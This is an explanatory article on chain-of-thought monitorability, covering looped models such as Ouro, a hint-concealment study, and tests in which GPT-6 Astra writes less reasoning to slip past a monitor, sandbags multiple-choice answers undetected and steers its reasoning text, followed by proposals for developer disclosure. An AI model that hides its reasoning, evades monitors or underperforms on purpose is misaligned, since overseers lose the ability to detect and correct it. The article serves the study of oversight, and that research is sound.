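Some models keep their written reasoning but do more hidden computation between tokens. A looped model runs its stack of layers several times before it produces each token:

next-token scores = output layer(M(M(… M(embeddings))))

Here M is the whole stack, and the model applies it T times. The Ouro model with 2.6 billion parameters has 48 layers and a default T of 4, so a vector passes through 192 layers in all. Unlike Coconut, Ouro still writes every step of its reasoning as a token, but it can do more computation for each token.

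Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran two Ouro models with 4, 6 and 8 loops. They gave the models a hint, such as the user's guess at the answer, and had another language model judge whether the written reasoning admitted to using it. Their score is

score = (share of successes that the monitor flags) / (share of successes due to the hint), up to a maximum of 1

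If a model gets a question right in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it, the hint accounts for three quarters of the successes in the hinted attempts. A monitor that flags half of the four hinted attempts scores 0.5/0.75, or 67%.

The changes were clearest when the prompt told the model to conceal the hint. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model ran 8 loops instead of 4, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. Accuracy mostly did not fall, and its changes were not significantly correlated with changes in monitorability.

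Extra loops may therefore help a model leave things out of its text, or they may just make it better at following the instruction to conceal. The logic set has only 50 questions, and 6 and 8 loops are more than the models normally use. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models also differ in training data.

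### What frontier models can do without writing

Ordinary language models already do a lot of reasoning in their hidden states without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths competition problem GPT-6 Astra can solve in a single forward pass, with no written steps. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

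OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but the model can leave its reasoning nearly blank on its own. In one test, researchers told it to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed more attacks, including some with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack.

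Monitoring a model's actions helps less against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, because an intentional mistake looks like an honest one. When researchers asked Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

Astra also has more control over what it writes. When its reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, it followed instructions about the text, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When asked to think about something other than the question, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

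Models still leave a record in their written reasoning when they work on hard tasks. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve maths problems while it worked on software, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument seems to hold for these problems, but it now applies to fewer tasks than it did for earlier models.

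OpenAI calls the overall change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. When Astra is under no pressure to hide anything, the decrease occurs mostly because its reasoning is shorter and less informative, and most of the gap with Sol closes when Astra's reasoning is longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside tester, was more cautious about interpreting the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests because Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated.

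### What is known about Astra's design

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built it with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. In *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Olson compares this to an assembly line that sends a product through the same few workstations repeatedly, and notes that a more powerful model that is cheaper to run is commercially appealing.

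The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

Kahn also reports the reply from OpenAI's researchers, who said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, promised more details later. He expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

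Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design, and that no frontier model is confirmed to reason in continuous states instead of text. The reports give no evidence that Astra works like Coconut. Astra writes a chain of thought, and the reports describe extra computation before each token.

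It is also unclear whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. But it also found that this control correlates with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, and extra loops are an obvious way to improve that ability. Greater capability in general could also make a model harder to monitor. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible.

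### Asking developers to disclose changes

FAIR published Coconut's design and code, so outsiders can check how it reasons. They can't do that for Astra. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers who adopt an architecture without monitorable reasoning explain the decision in the model's system card. Davies and Bearman go further and ask frontier developers to report five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and the relevant architecture specifications
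- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- how faithful it is on several kinds of test
- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions

Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none reports all five items, but each has been reported by at least one of them.

Developers have reasons to resist disclosing their models' raw reasoning and architecture. Rivals could train on the reasoning or copy the architecture, and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic has said that it would generally share architectural details with outside evaluators when those details are highly relevant to risk, but that they carry a high risk of leaking. Davies and Bearman would therefore restrict access to governments, accredited researchers and similar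 bodies. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already examined raw reasoning from several developers under agreed terms.

Korbak and colleagues object to firm promises to keep written reasoning as it is, because supervising the reasoning directly during training might make models safer, and such a promise could rule that out. They also decline to recommend showing raw reasoning to all users, because developers might then train it to look respectable.

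Disclosure also leaves the developer to decide what to do about reduced monitorability. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. According to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, Pachocki said at the launch that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if monitoring degraded beyond a certain level. The system card makes a similar commitment but doesn't state the level, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a future model had crossed it.
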